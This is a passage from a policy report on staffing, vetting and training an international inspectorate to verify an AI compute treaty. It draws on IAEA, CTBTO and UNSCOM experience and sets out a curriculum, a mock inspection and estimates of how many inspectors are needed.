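Britain has had worse delays and seems to have recovered. Its vetting service aims to finish 85 percent of Security Checks within 25 days and 85 percent of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days. In 2022 the share finished on time fell as low as 15 percent for Security Checks and 7 percent for Developed Vetting, according to *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* by the NAO, the government's auditors. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025) that the service was meeting all its targets. He said much the same in *Defence* (2026), but outsiders can't check his statements because the government does not publish detailed figures.

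These delays would matter most for the separate American verification effort in the draft treaty, which would depend on classified intelligence. The example mandate gives states 120 days to file their chip registers. An analyst who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day the treaty took effect and waited 243 days would start reading the intelligence about four months after the registers were due.

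### What the IAEA does instead

The IAEA can check a recruit's identity, qualifications and references, but it has no police or intelligence files to search. It relies more on rules about how staff handle information. Its statute forbids them to take instructions from a government or to disclose industrial secrets they learn at work. The penalties are weak, however. The agency can dismiss someone who leaks, but only a government can prosecute, and the agency may first have to waive the person's immunity.

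The agency's standard safeguards agreement also restricts each country's information to staff who need it for their work, so an inspector assigned to Japan has no automatic right to read the file on Brazil. The Additional Protocol requires a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets, and the agency's board approves and reviews that regime.

Each state can also refuse particular inspectors. The IAEA proposes inspectors by name, and the state has 30 days to accept or reject each one, according to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides. The agency's standard agreement also lets a state object later, even to someone who has inspected there for years. The agency must then propose someone else, though its board can take up the matter if repeated refusals hinder inspections. The Additional Protocol makes approval easier by treating three months of silence as consent. An AI inspectorate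 with 100 inspectors and 50 member states would need up to 5,000 of these approvals, and would need them in advance because nobody could arrange them within the mandate's 24-hour deadline for access.

Iran has shown how a state can misuse this right. It objected to two inspectors in June 2010, and the IAEA replied that it had full confidence in their professionalism and impartiality (IAEA's *Inspectors in Iran* (2010)). In September 2023, Iran removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. The IAEA said they had unique knowledge of uranium enrichment and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, condemned the step as "disproportionate and unprecedented" (Axios' *IAEA* (2023)), but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

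An AI inspectorate would be more vulnerable to states refusing inspectors, because only a handful of its staff might have its rarest skills. If six analysts could judge a training run, a state could exclude a third of them by refusing two. The chemical weapons treaty offers a partial remedy. Members can strike names from the list of inspectors in advance, but they can't remove anyone from an inspection team once they learn that the inspection is coming. An AI treaty could also cap refusals within each specialty.

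An inspector's own government can complicate hiring. In 2005 IAEA officials told GAO that hiring satellite-image analysts could be difficult because the posts were so sensitive that candidates might need their governments' approval. GAO did not report how often governments refused. The likely concern is that analysts trained on military satellite images know what those satellites can detect. Commercial imagery has improved a great deal since then, so an inspectorate could probably find analysts who had never worked with classified images. It would have more trouble hiring chip specialists from intelligence agencies, because their knowledge has no commercial equivalent.

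### Borrowed experts in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM needed people who knew weapons programs from the inside, and most of them worked for governments that had run one. Governments lent these experts and usually paid their salaries. The United States also lent a U-2 spy plane.

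The arrangement helped inspectors discover that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. They relied on information from governments and suppliers. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological warfare agents, and in August it admitted putting them into weapons.

Iraq also hid documents and moved them ahead of the inspectors. From 1996, inspectors carried radio scanners to listen to the Iraqis doing this. It was a reasonable way to detect cheating, but the recordings also interested intelligence agencies that wanted to know how Saddam Hussein's bodyguards communicated. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's work to spy on Iraq for its own purposes. According to The Washington Post, the United States hid listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the inspectors' cameras, without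 telling the commission.

By then the inspectors had left. Iraq had expelled the American inspectors in November 1997 and two months later blocked a team because too many of its members were American or British. The last inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and no inspectors returned to look for these weapons until November 2002.

Iraq had obstructed inspections from the beginning, when it had much less reason to complain, so the spying was not the only cause. But the reports showed that Iraq's standard accusation of spying was partly true, and other governments could no longer dismiss it. The Security Council replaced the commission with a new one, whose staff were UN employees paid out of Iraq's oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that the commission give them none in return.

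An AI inspectorate should adopt both rules from the start. It would also need to guard its equipment against its own members. An American agency might be tempted to hide something in a camera or network tap in a Chinese data center, and one discovery could end inspections in China. Outsiders would also try to compromise the inspectorate. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car parked next to the OPCW's headquarters.

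### What there is to hide in a data center

How much an inspector needs to see depends on the kind of secret. Model weights are a trained model's parameters, and anyone who copies them has the model. Training methods include the code, the choice of data and the many small tricks that make a large run succeed.

| Secret | What inspectors need from it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Proof that the file matches its hash and came from the declared run | Nobody; a guarded computer at the site reads the file |
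| Training methods | Enough code and logs to estimate the computation | A few named analysts, in a room at the site |
| Chip designs | A reference to compare with chips that a laboratory takes apart | Laboratory specialists acceptable to the designer's government |
| Military workloads | The number of chips and, ideally, how much training they did | Host-state staff only; foreign inspectors count the chips |

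Model weights are the most valuable secret but perhaps the easiest to protect, because they are too large for an inspector to memorize. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up hundreds of gigabytes. But a training method may fit in one sentence. An analyst who reads the code to check a declared training run can't forget a clever idea in it, and an exit search won't reveal what the analyst remembers. Requiring inspectors to wait before joining AI companies protects such ideas only during the wait, and it doesn't stop inspectors from telling a government.

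Inspecting a chip may expose secrets that belong to a country other than the one being inspected. If inspectors took an Nvidia chip from a Chinese data center to compare its circuits with the original design, China might not object, but Nvidia and the American government would strongly object to Chinese specialists in the laboratory seeing that design. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. The treaty would need to provide an exemption, or the laboratory would need licenses covering many of its staff.

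Military workloads could include planning operations, analyzing intelligence and designing weapons. Even the times when a cluster is busy might reveal an operation under way. Governments have resisted inspections over secrecy before. When the US Senate consented to the Additional Protocol in 2004, one condition was that regulations limit inspections of nuclear facilities, or exempt the facilities, where inspections could compromise sensitive commercial or national security information, according to GAO. American senators would surely ask for at least as much in an AI treaty, and China would expect the same.

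### Ways to limit what inspectors learn

Mixed-nationality teams make findings more believable. If an American and a Chinese inspector both sign a chip count, neither government can easily call it a fabrication. But mixing nationalities does not protect secrets, because each added nationality means one more government might learn what its inspectors saw.

Tiered access is better for that. All inspectors could see serial numbers, seals and power readings, a smaller group could see logs, and a few people could read code at the site. Under the example mandate, most inspectors would count and trace chips, so they would never need the upper tiers. But some violations show up only when someone combines information from different tiers. For example, an inspector might know that the servers in one hall were cold on Tuesday, while an analyst knows that the logs put a large job there that day. Someone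 has to see both facts to notice the conflict, and foreign spies would try hardest to recruit that person.

Equipment that reports only yes or no would keep inspectors from seeing any secret information. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a device for nuclear material, but it never went into routine use. The device would measure a closed container and show a green light if there was more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium inside, without revealing the plutonium's shape or exact mass.

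An AI version might report whether a cluster's training stayed under the treaty's limit. The question would have to be fixed in advance, because inspectors who could change it could learn much more than a yes or no. If each question halved the range in which the total could lie, ten answers would narrow it to 1/1,024 of the original range.

False alarms are another difficulty. Nuclear Policy 101 cites IAEA guidance that sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent. At that rate, a device that ran 200 checks a year on honest operators would raise about ten false alarms. Because a red light comes with no explanation, the operators could clear themselves only by revealing the information the device was meant to hide.

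Both sides also have to trust the device. The host fears that it will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it. Two physicists, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, built a prototype warhead detector around a 1970s processor, reasoning that nobody at the time could have designed a back door into it for use in warhead inspections. A chip that old can count radiation pulses and could perhaps compare power readings with a limit, but it can't rerun part of a training job. That takes modern AI chips, which one of the two countries will probably have designed.

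The worst option is for the host state to clear foreign inspectors itself. Few foreigners would meet its residence rules, the process could take most of a year, and the host could withdraw a clearance whenever an inspector became inconvenient. Applicants would also have to tell a rival government about their debts, relationships and past mistakes, which it could use to blackmail them. Governments know that such records are valuable. In 2015 the United States disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, and American officials blamed China. The host should have a limited right to refuse individual inspectors, but no right to investigate them.

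A workable system would probably use mixed teams for counting chips, tiered access for logs and code, and yes-or-no devices for the few questions simple enough to suit them.

### American and Chinese inspectors at each other's sites

The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties avoid part of this problem by barring citizens of either country from the team when one member demands an inspection of another. An AI treaty could hardly copy that rule, because most of the people who have managed very large training runs work for American or Chinese companies, and the example mandate requires inspectors from both countries to approve the larger permitted runs in person. Britain, Canada and Japan could supply some specialists, but China would see them as American allies. It might prefer Brazilians or Singaporeans, few of whom have done this work.

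Reciprocity would discourage some abuses. If the United States refused ten Chinese inspectors, China could refuse ten Americans, and both would lose access they wanted. American and Soviet inspectors lived beside each other's missile factories for 13 years on similar terms. However, they monitored what left the factories, while an analyst who does a good job of reading training code learns something useful from it.

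Nobody has a good way to deal with a suspected leak. If a Chinese training method appeared in an American model six months after an inspection, an inspector might have passed it on, an employee might have sold it, or American engineers might have thought of it themselves. The inspectorate would need the suspect's own government to investigate, and that government might itself have received the secret.

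Military clusters are the largest gap. The two countries might agree to let foreign inspectors count the chips in them but not ask how the chips are used. A military cluster of 20,000 H100s running at full speed could reach the mandate's limit in about 14 hours, and inspectors could not detect this even if they had counted every chip correctly.

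## Training inspectors before and after a treaty takes effect

Even expert recruits would need training before they inspected anything, because an engineer who has run data centers for ten years has probably never searched one for something its owner was hiding. Two nuclear organizations in Vienna train inspectors. The IAEA's recruits start real inspections within months. The CTBTO has been preparing inspectors since 1997 but has never sent one on a real inspection, because its treaty is not in force. An AI inspectorate would have to start as the CTBTO did, training at practice sites with invented violations, and be ready to conduct real inspections, as the IAEA does, when its treaty took effect.

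### The IAEA's introductory course

The IAEA expects recruits to have professional expertise already. In its vacancy notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), it asked for a degree in a subject such as physics, engineering or information analysis, and at least five years of relevant experience. Appointees had to be available for all of a six-month training program, from March to August 2026, before they took up inspection duties. Training therefore takes up a sixth of their initial three-year contract.

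The training was shorter in 2001, when new inspectors took a ten-week introductory course (IAEA Bulletin, 2001). It brought everyone to the same level of knowledge about how countries produce and use nuclear fuel, then taught the basics of auditing nuclear accounts, using seals and cameras, and measuring material without damaging it. Recruits then practiced at a reactor, where they audited the records, verified fresh and spent fuel, and wrote up the results as they would after a normal inspection. The newer program may include this exercise and other courses that used to be separate, which could explain part of the increase from ten weeks to six months.

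IAEA recruits also have to pass tests. In 2010, a class of 13 took written and oral exams and finished with an inspection exercise at an operating power plant, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Training the IAEA Inspectors* (2010).

In 2001, new inspectors completed introductory training and then went into the field with experienced ones. Within a year or two they came back for courses on measuring equipment and more complicated facilities. After the discovery of Iraq's secret program, the agency had also added courses on finding undeclared activity. Two taught inspectors what signs to look for, and a third trained them to notice and remember details of buildings and equipment that didn't fit a country's declaration. An AI inspectorate should teach these observation skills early, because an inspector walking through a data hall may be the only person to notice a discrepancy, such as half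 the servers being cold.

In 2005 the IAEA began a formal process for qualifying its inspectors. An AI inspectorate should have one from the start, because passing a course is weak evidence that someone can do the job at an unfamiliar site with an impatient host.

### Mentors and instructors

Officials told GAO that new IAEA inspectors need one to two years to become fully capable. If that period includes the introductory training, a recruit on a three-year contract is fully capable for only one to two years of it.

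GAO found that courses alone were not enough. The work is so specialized that even people with advanced degrees and previous careers needed mentoring, and American officials feared that senior inspectors would retire before passing on what they knew. Money only partly solves this problem, because the people best able to teach are also the ones the agency most needs in the field, and an enrichment expert teaching in Vienna cannot visit enrichment plants at the same time.

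An AI inspectorate would begin with no experienced AI inspectors. It could pair each recruit with a former IAEA or OPCW inspector, who would know how hosts delay and distract a team, and with a professional data center auditor. Neither mentor would have done the whole job, but the recruit would learn most of it from the two of them.

The IAEA also trains people who may never become its inspectors. Since 1983 it has run a traineeship for young graduates and junior professionals, mostly from countries with little or no nuclear industry, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards training*. For ten months, trainees attend workshops, work with mentors and practice at nuclear facilities. Some later join the agency, and others work for the authorities that oversee nuclear material in their own countries. In the 2010s the program took only six to eight people every two years.

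An AI inspectorate would have good reason to run similar training on a larger scale, because ten months is probably enough to teach a capable engineer from Kenya or Brazil to count chips, check seals and keep a register. These trainees would give the inspectorate some neutral staff for the work that needs the most people.

### The CTBTO's training cycles

The CTBTO started planning its training in early 1997, within months of its treaty opening for signature. It has since completed three training cycles and has a roster of about 170 surrogate inspectors, its name for experts trained before the treaty is in force. The CTBTO says they stay on the roster as long as their governments keep nominating them, they refresh their skills and they remain physically fit.

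The third training cycle was meant to add 50 people. CTBTO's *Information and guidance for candidates for the 3rd OSI training cycle* set out three stages that would start in October 2016 and last about three and a half years.

| Stage | Courses | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Two weeks of basics, then a week each on safety, on visual observation and radiation, and on working in the field | 5 weeks |
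| Advanced training | A three-week advanced course, then one or two weeks on each of five groups of techniques, such as seismic methods or overflights | 10 weeks, of which each person took about 6 |
| Leadership and practice | A week on leadership and working with people, then a two-week field exercise | 3 weeks |

Nobody had to attend more than 15 of the 18 weeks, or about four weeks a year. Most experts could keep their regular jobs on that schedule, but someone who learned a technique in the first year could have forgotten much of it by the field exercise. The cycle ended in 2021, later than planned, probably because of the pandemic.

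The CTBTO's training program now runs continuously, so new people can join between cycles. In late 2023, 36 trainees from 17 countries took a six-day introductory course, according to CTBTO's *Surrogate Inspector Trainees Gain Valuable Insights with new OSI Training Programme*. They practiced negotiating access to a site, then planned and carried out a small field mission while an instructor played the host country's representative. In the safety course that followed, 77 trainees had to bring back samples and memory cards with a record of who had handled them. Inspectors for an AI treaty could do much the same exercise with copied log files.

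Every year, the staff check whether each person on the roster has completed their assigned refresher work. Gonzalez, Solomons and Wangari explain in *Enhancing On-Site Inspection Training through Online and Computer-Based Training* that anyone who hasn't is marked "pending refresher" until they show that they are still competent. The online library has more than 35 modules of 60 to 90 minutes each, or roughly a working week of study. Trainees rate the online tools 4.65 out of 5 for effectiveness, but this rating doesn't measure how well the trainees would perform on an inspection.

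### The exercises in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia

The CTBTO has held three full-scale exercises, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. Between these, it tests parts of the system in smaller exercises. One in Hungary in 2024 was the last major rehearsal for the Namibia exercise, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025).

The exercises show how slowly an inspectorate builds its abilities. Summers and Bramnik list 17 inspection techniques in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*. Inspectors left out eight of them in Kazakhstan and two in Jordan. The CTBTO expected to have 14 fully available for Namibia. Drilling for radioactive samples might provide the most convincing proof of an underground explosion, but inspectors have never practiced it in a full exercise, and the CTBTO had only a concept for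 it in preparing for Namibia.

The exercise in Kazakhstan exposed gaps in the draft manual. Gordon MacLeod, who managed the Jordan exercise, compared an inspection to a car whose parts may all work separately but not together. According to Global Issues' *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014), he said the "perceptions, interpretations and actions of the individual inspectors" were a further complication. A research paper on both exercises recommended better logistics and data integration for Namibia, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*.

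A task force that included experts from member states wrote the Namibian scenario. It chose several locations, planned what evidence inspectors should find there, and predicted the team's movements so that organizers could introduce events to speed up or disrupt its work. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, reported that inspectors were searching about 900 square kilometers for planted sites. At N$150 million, or roughly US$9 million, the exercise cost about US$36,000 for each of its 250 participants.

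The organizers of the nuclear monitoring exercise in Erongo used artificial data and no nuclear material, according to Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026). Soil in parts of the region is naturally rich in uranium, which presumably made the radiation readings harder to interpret. One group played the inspectors, another the inspected state, and others the countries that had asked for the inspection. The CTBTO shipped in about 150 tonnes of equipment and brought in outside evaluators, according to Xinhua.

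Four days before the exercise was due to end, CTBTO head Robert Floyd said in an interview that it was very realistic and that nobody can foresee everything by planning on paper (Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026)). The CTBTO does not appear to have published an evaluation by early December, so it is too early to say how well the inspectors did.

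### What exercises can and cannot prove

Courses usually teach one skill at a time, so it takes exercises to show what goes wrong when people with different skills depend on one another. In an AI inspection, the engineers might choose the right servers to open but give the forensic examiner a list whose server names don't match the logs. Two inspectors might interpret the access rules differently in front of the host, who would hold them to the stricter reading. Exercises also show how long the work takes, and current estimates for authenticating chips are still guesses.

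But an exercise is a poor test of whether the experts on a roster would turn up. The participants in Namibia knew the dates well in advance, whereas a real inspection would give them only days' notice. Suppose six people on a roster know a particular technique, and each has a 50 percent chance of being free at short notice. The chance of getting fewer than two is 7 in 64, or 11 percent. The treaty's nationality rules might also exclude some of them. Unannounced call-ups, in which everyone on the roster has to say within a few hours whether they could travel, would be a cheap way to measure availability.

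In a training exercise, the host is too cooperative because the part is played by a colleague who has no secrets to protect and nothing at stake once the exercise ends. The inspectors also know that somebody has planted evidence, so they expect to find it. On a real inspection there may be nothing to find, and they have to decide when they have looked hard enough.

Even a perfect record in a few exercises proves little. If a team succeeds in all of n exercises, the lowest true success rate that is still consistent with this, at 95 percent confidence, is

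p = 0.05^(1/n)

If inspectors find the cheating in three exercises out of three, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on their detection rate is only 37 percent. Ten straight successes raise that bound to 74 percent, and 29 raise it to 90 percent. An AI inspectorate would therefore learn more from dozens of short exercises in a single server hall than from one large exercise every decade. Even 29 successes would only show that inspectors can find the kinds of cheating the organizers thought of.

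Real inspections show how operators behave when they have something to lose, though they can still miss violations. The IAEA inspected Iraq for years without finding its secret nuclear program. An AI inspectorate could get some experience with such operators before a treaty took effect if friendly governments let trainees inspect each other's national supercomputers, where the staff would have secrets to protect.

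### A curriculum for AI inspectors

The following curriculum is for an inspectorate with the example mandate's duties. Like the IAEA's, it is designed for recruits who already know their trades, because a few months of training can teach an electrical engineer to inspect but can't turn a model tester into an electrical engineer. The hours are estimates that the inspectorate would have to test with its first class.

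Everyone starts with a common course of 240 hours, or six weeks, so that each specialist understands what the others are doing.

| Subject | Hours |
|---|---|
| AI chips, servers and data centers, including a week at a working site | 48 |
| Observation, interviews and negotiation with the host, often through an interpreter | 40 |
| The treaty, inspectors' powers and managed access | 32 |
| How companies train models, and what training leaves in the logs | 32 |
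| Handling evidence and writing reports | 32 |
| Random sampling and estimating computation | 24 |
| Protecting secrets | 16 |
| Electrical and other site safety | 8 |
| Tests and feedback | 8 |

Lawyers take the whole course, including the week among the servers, because someone who has never seen an operator replace a failed part will write bad rules about broken seals. Evaluators probably need the lessons on interviewing more than anyone, even though they may be tempted to skip them, because they are used to developers who want to help.

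The class then splits into five tracks.

| Track | Weeks | What trainees learn | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 6 | Rerunning declared jobs, estimating computation from logs, and recognizing fabricated records | Sort 20 training records into honest and fabricated |
| Data-center engineers | 6 | Finding hidden capacity, opening servers, authenticating chips, and maintaining seals, cameras and network taps | Estimate a building's capacity, and find altered chips among genuine ones |
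| Forensic examiners | 5 | Copying logs from thousands of machines, checking timestamps and hashes, and working without taking secrets away | Find the deleted hours in a cluster's records |
| Analysts | 8 | Tracing chips through invoices and customs data, reading satellite images and electricity records, and weighing rival explanations | Rank ten suspicious buildings, of which one is a violation |
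| Lawyers | 4 | Testing definitions against real logs, negotiating access, and writing findings that survive a challenge | Defend a finding against a lawyer acting for the host |

Evaluators should spend at least three of their six weeks on fabricated records, since they already know how to run a job and compare results. The institutes' red teams could create these records, which would be good practice for them too. The analysts' track is the longest because it covers several trades, and no recruit is likely to know all of them. For example, a customs investigator will need most of the time for learning to read satellite images, while an imagery analyst will need it for invoices.

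After the tracks, the class comes back together for a week of practice and a two-week mock inspection. The whole program takes 13 weeks for lawyers, 14 for forensic examiners, 15 for evaluators and engineers, and 17 for analysts. If recruits had six months, as at the IAEA, they would have nine to 13 weeks left for supervised inspections or, before the treaty took effect, trial visits to volunteer sites. The number of people the inspectorate needs determines how early training must begin for it to open on time.

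Experts on a roster could take the same program in parts, as the CTBTO's roster experts do. About a third of the common course would work online, but inspectors have to learn in person how to open a server without damaging it.

### A mock inspection with 24 dummy servers

The mock inspection uses one data center hall with 400 servers and 3,200 H100s, run by its normal staff. Renting that many chips for two weeks would cost about $2 million at $2 per chip-hour, though a national laboratory might lend an older cluster for less.

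Before the trainees arrive, a small scenario team replaces 24 servers with dummies bearing the original serial-number stickers, a method described in the Super Micro indictment. In the scenario, the 192 missing chips are running in a rented warehouse, where they could reach the mandate's training limit in about two months. The team also edits the logs so the dummies appear to have been working normally. It creates invoices and electricity bills for the warehouse and mixes them with those of several innocent companies.

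The scenario includes an innocent oddity as well. Ten other servers are away for repair, and the paperwork is a mess.

A team of ten has two weeks to complete the inspection:

1. On the first morning the team gets a call and has 24 hours to reach the gate with its equipment.
2. On days 2 and 3 it holds an opening meeting, tours the building and compares the power readings with the declaration. The host closes one row of racks, saying that it holds a customer's secrets, and the lawyer has to negotiate some access to it.
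3. On days 4 to 6 the engineers open a random sample of servers, switch them on and read the chips' own numbers. The forensic examiner copies the logs, and the evaluators rerun part of a declared job.
4. On day 7 the analysts, who have been working in a separate office, explain what they think the invoices show.
5. On day 8 the team presents its preliminary findings. The host blames the repair shop for everything.
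6. On days 9 and 10 the team checks the host's explanation and writes its report, and the scenario team then reveals what it did.

The engineers need to open 46 of the 400 servers to have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one dummy. If a pair of inspectors takes half an hour for each server, that is 46 person-hours of work. A team that does everything right will still miss every dummy about one time in 20, so there has to be another way to catch the cheating. The dummies use almost no electricity, which lowers the hall's power use by about 6 percent when it is busy. The edited logs show those servers as working, so an engineer and a forensic examiner who compared their findings would see the contradiction.

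Half of the mock inspections should contain no violation, and the trainees should not know which half. If every exercise had something to find, they would learn to keep looking until they could accuse someone. During the practice week before the mock inspection, each team should also do four one-day versions, some with violations and some without. A team that guessed would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five inspections right.

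### What counts as a pass

Outside evaluators should grade the team, because the instructors have an interest in seeing their own students pass.

| What evaluators check | To pass |
|---|---|
| Speed | The whole team is at the gate within 24 hours, with working equipment |
| Sampling | The sample is random and large enough, and the team opens every chosen server or records why it couldn't |
| Violation | The team identifies at least one dummy, or notices the power and log discrepancy and asks to open more servers |
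| Innocent oddity | The team reports the repairs as explained or unresolved, and doesn't call them a violation |
| Computation | The evaluators' estimate for the declared job is within 25 percent of the true figure |
| Evidence | An outside examiner can trace every copied record to its source and confirm its hash |
| Secrets | Nobody without permission learns a marked secret that the scenario team hid in the training code |
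| Report | Three reviewers who were not there can reach the same conclusion from the evidence in it |

A team should fail a training exercise if it makes a false accusation, breaks the chain of evidence or leaks a secret, whatever its other results. In a real inspection, any of these mistakes could make governments stop trusting the inspectorate. A team that fails on speed or sampling can repeat that part after a few days of practice.

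A team can pass because a strong engineer makes up for a weak one, so each trainee should also pass the track's final test individually. Trainees should then complete at least three supervised inspections, at two or more kinds of site, before signing a finding. Team leaders need more experience, perhaps assisting on ten inspections first. The first few leaders would have to come from the IAEA or the OPCW because nobody else would qualify.

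The training exercise has to be hard enough that trainees can fail it. An inspectorate that needs staff urgently and has already paid for their training will be tempted to pass everyone, and member states that want their own citizens on the teams will add to the pressure. If everyone in a class passes, the exercise was probably too easy.

### Revising the material

Much of the IAEA's 2001 course would still be useful because plutonium behaves the same way now. Training material on AI would go out of date much faster. Twelve years passed between the exercises in Jordan and Namibia. A course on AI training written in 2014, the year of the Jordan exercise, would not have mentioned the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, because nobody had invented it yet.

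| Material | How often to revise it | What should prompt an earlier change |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and workload analysis | Every six months | A new method that changes what honest logs look like |
| Chips, servers and cooling | Every year | A new chip reaching declared sites |
| Smuggling methods | Every three months | A new prosecution or an unexplained loss of chips |
| Treaty rules and forms | Every year | A council decision |
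| Interviewing, observation and evidence handling | Every three years | A finding that fails because of how inspectors gathered it |
| Mock inspection scenarios | Every time | None, because former trainees will talk |

Keeping the courses up to date would take a permanent training staff. The common course has 80 hours on hardware and training methods, and the evaluators' track has another 240. If half of those 320 hours needed rewriting every year, and each hour of teaching took 20 hours to prepare, the work would take two people full time. Evaluation institutes could do much of the rewriting, since their staff work with new models as they appear. Lending an instructor for a month would cost an institute much less than lending an inspector for three years.

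Qualified inspectors also need the updates. The CTBTO's yearly check would suit most of them, but evaluators should have one every six months. Anyone who missed an update would be listed as "pending", as on the CTBTO's roster, and could join an inspection but not sign its technical findings. Engineers should also handle each new type of chip before they have to authenticate one.

The course would have to keep its older lessons, because old chips remain useful for breaking the treaty. In 2030 an inspector might need to recognize both that year's newest processor and an H100 from 2023. By then, few instructors would have an H100 to practice on unless the inspectorate had kept some.

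## Size and timetable of an AI inspectorate

The number of people an inspectorate must train depends on how many sites it must visit and how often. Nobody can know that before a treaty exists. When Canada (1987) studied the inspectorate that a chemical weapons treaty would need, staffing was the hardest thing to quantify without trial inspections. A rough estimate is still useful because it shows which assumptions matter most.

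### Inspectors for 200 sites

The number of fully trained inspectors needed is

I = S × V × T × D / A

where S is the number of declared sites, V the visits to each site per year, T the number of people on a team, D the days each person spends on a visit, including travel and reporting, and A the days per year that one inspector can spend on such work.

Suppose the example mandate covers 200 sites, and a team of five visits each one four times a year. Each visit takes eight days, perhaps five at the site, one traveling and two writing the report. That makes 32,000 person-days a year. If each inspector can spend 150 days a year on this work, the inspectorate needs about 213 inspectors. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

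| Assumption | Easier case | Inspectors | Harder case | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 sites | 100 | 107 | 500 | 533 |
| 4 visits a year | 2 | 107 | 12 | 640 |
| Teams of 5 | 3 | 128 | 10 | 427 |
| 8 days per visit | 5 | 133 | 12 | 320 |
| 150 deployable days | 180 | 178 | 100 | 320 |

Errors also multiply. If all five assumptions were too optimistic by a quarter, the inspectorate would need almost 700 inspectors.

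The number of sites is the least certain assumption. The world had about 500 large data centers in 2024, but many held no AI chips, and a treaty might persuade states to gather their chips in fewer places. The number of visits depends on what governments will accept. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements and found weaker rules in treaties with many members, even when the weapons were equally dangerous. Their scores depend on weights they chose, but the finding suggests that four visits a year to every site may be more than a treaty with many members would allow.

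A team of five people working for five days is also small for a very large site. At a data center with 100,000 H100s, examining the random sample of 299 chips would take about 50 person-days, twice the team's 25. The team could spread the sample over the year's four visits and check 75 chips each time, but each visit would then have only a 53 percent chance of revealing that 1,000 chips were missing.

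### Duties the formula leaves out

The mandate also requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve the larger permitted training runs at the site. Suppose 20 busy sites each need one inspector from each country on duty around the clock. The Netherlands' *Dimension et structure d'un organe d'inspection en matière de désarmement chimique* (1984), a plan for a chemical weapons inspectorate, assumed that keeping one inspector always on duty takes three to five people, allowing for shifts, leave and illness. The 40 posts would then need 120 to 200 people, nearly as many as all the routine visits require. Most of these people would not be needed if operators could start these runs only during office hours.

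A team must also be ready to reach a suspected site within a day. Keeping ten people on call at all times would require a rota of 40 inspectors, each on call one week in four. While on call, they could write reports but couldn't go on another visit.

Host states also need staff to accompany the inspectors. A country with 80 of the 200 sites would receive 320 visits a year. If it assigned one escort to each inspector for six days, it would need about 64 escorts.

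### Trainees

An inspectorate with 213 qualified inspectors has to employ more than 213 people, because replacements take time to learn the job. Canada recognized this in another paper on chemical weapons, Canada's *Factors Involved in Determining Verification Inspectorate Personnel and Resource Requirements* (1988), which suggested hiring "back-up inspectors" in advance if training took long. The number of trainees is

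trainees = inspectors × years of training / productive years

If inspectors serve seven years after qualifying, about 30 of the 213 leave each year. If their replacements take 1.5 years to become fully competent, the inspectorate needs about 46 people in training at any time. With only three years of service after qualifying, 71 leave each year and the number in training rises to 107.

These figures count only the years after qualifying, whereas a limit on total service would also include training. A seven-year limit like the OPCW's would therefore leave 5.5 productive years and require 58 trainees. If everyone left after a single three-year contract, the inspectorate would need as many trainees as inspectors.

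### A comparison with nuclear inspections

In 2023, IAEA inspectors carried out 3,136 verifications and spent 14,302 days in the field on them, according to the agency's figures. That is between four and five person-days per verification. The AI inspectorate would make only 800 visits, but each would take 30 person-days in the field, for a total of 24,000.

The assumption of 150 deployable days looks optimistic. Each inspector would make almost 19 trips a year and spend about 112 days in the field. The IAEA has a core group of just over 275 inspectors (IAEA), who average about 52 days in the field. If AI inspectors averaged the same, the inspectorate would need about 460 of them.

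The Dutch planners of 1984 assumed even less time, 40 inspection days per inspector per year, based on existing international organizations. At that rate, 20,000 person-days on site would require 500 inspectors. IAEA inspectors presumably spend much of the rest of the year preparing visits, evaluating results and taking courses. An AI inspectorate could give more of that work to other staff, but would have to hire them. Frequent travel is also tiring. *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) quotes an agency official who complained that inspectors are expected to fly economy class for ten hours and then inspect a facility.

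The inspectorate might be able to visit less often once it trusted a country's declarations. The IAEA does this in states where it has concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use, for example by checking spent fuel at some power plants once a year instead of every three months. In the agency's figures from 1980 to 2022, each additional state under these lighter arrangements is associated with about 176 fewer inspection days a year, after allowing for other factors. The true reduction is probably smaller, since safeguards specialists had expected about 5 percent overall. An AI inspectorate shouldn't expect any reduction in its first years, because the IAEA had to inspect states more closely before it could reduce inspections.

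Forecasts of this kind can come reasonably close. The Dutch paper predicted that a chemical weapons inspectorate would need 125 to 165 inspectors in its first ten years. In 1998, a year after the treaty took effect, the OPCW was planning for 211. But the Dutch already knew roughly what inspectors would have to do under the treaty, and this is much less clear for AI.

### Other staff and the total cost

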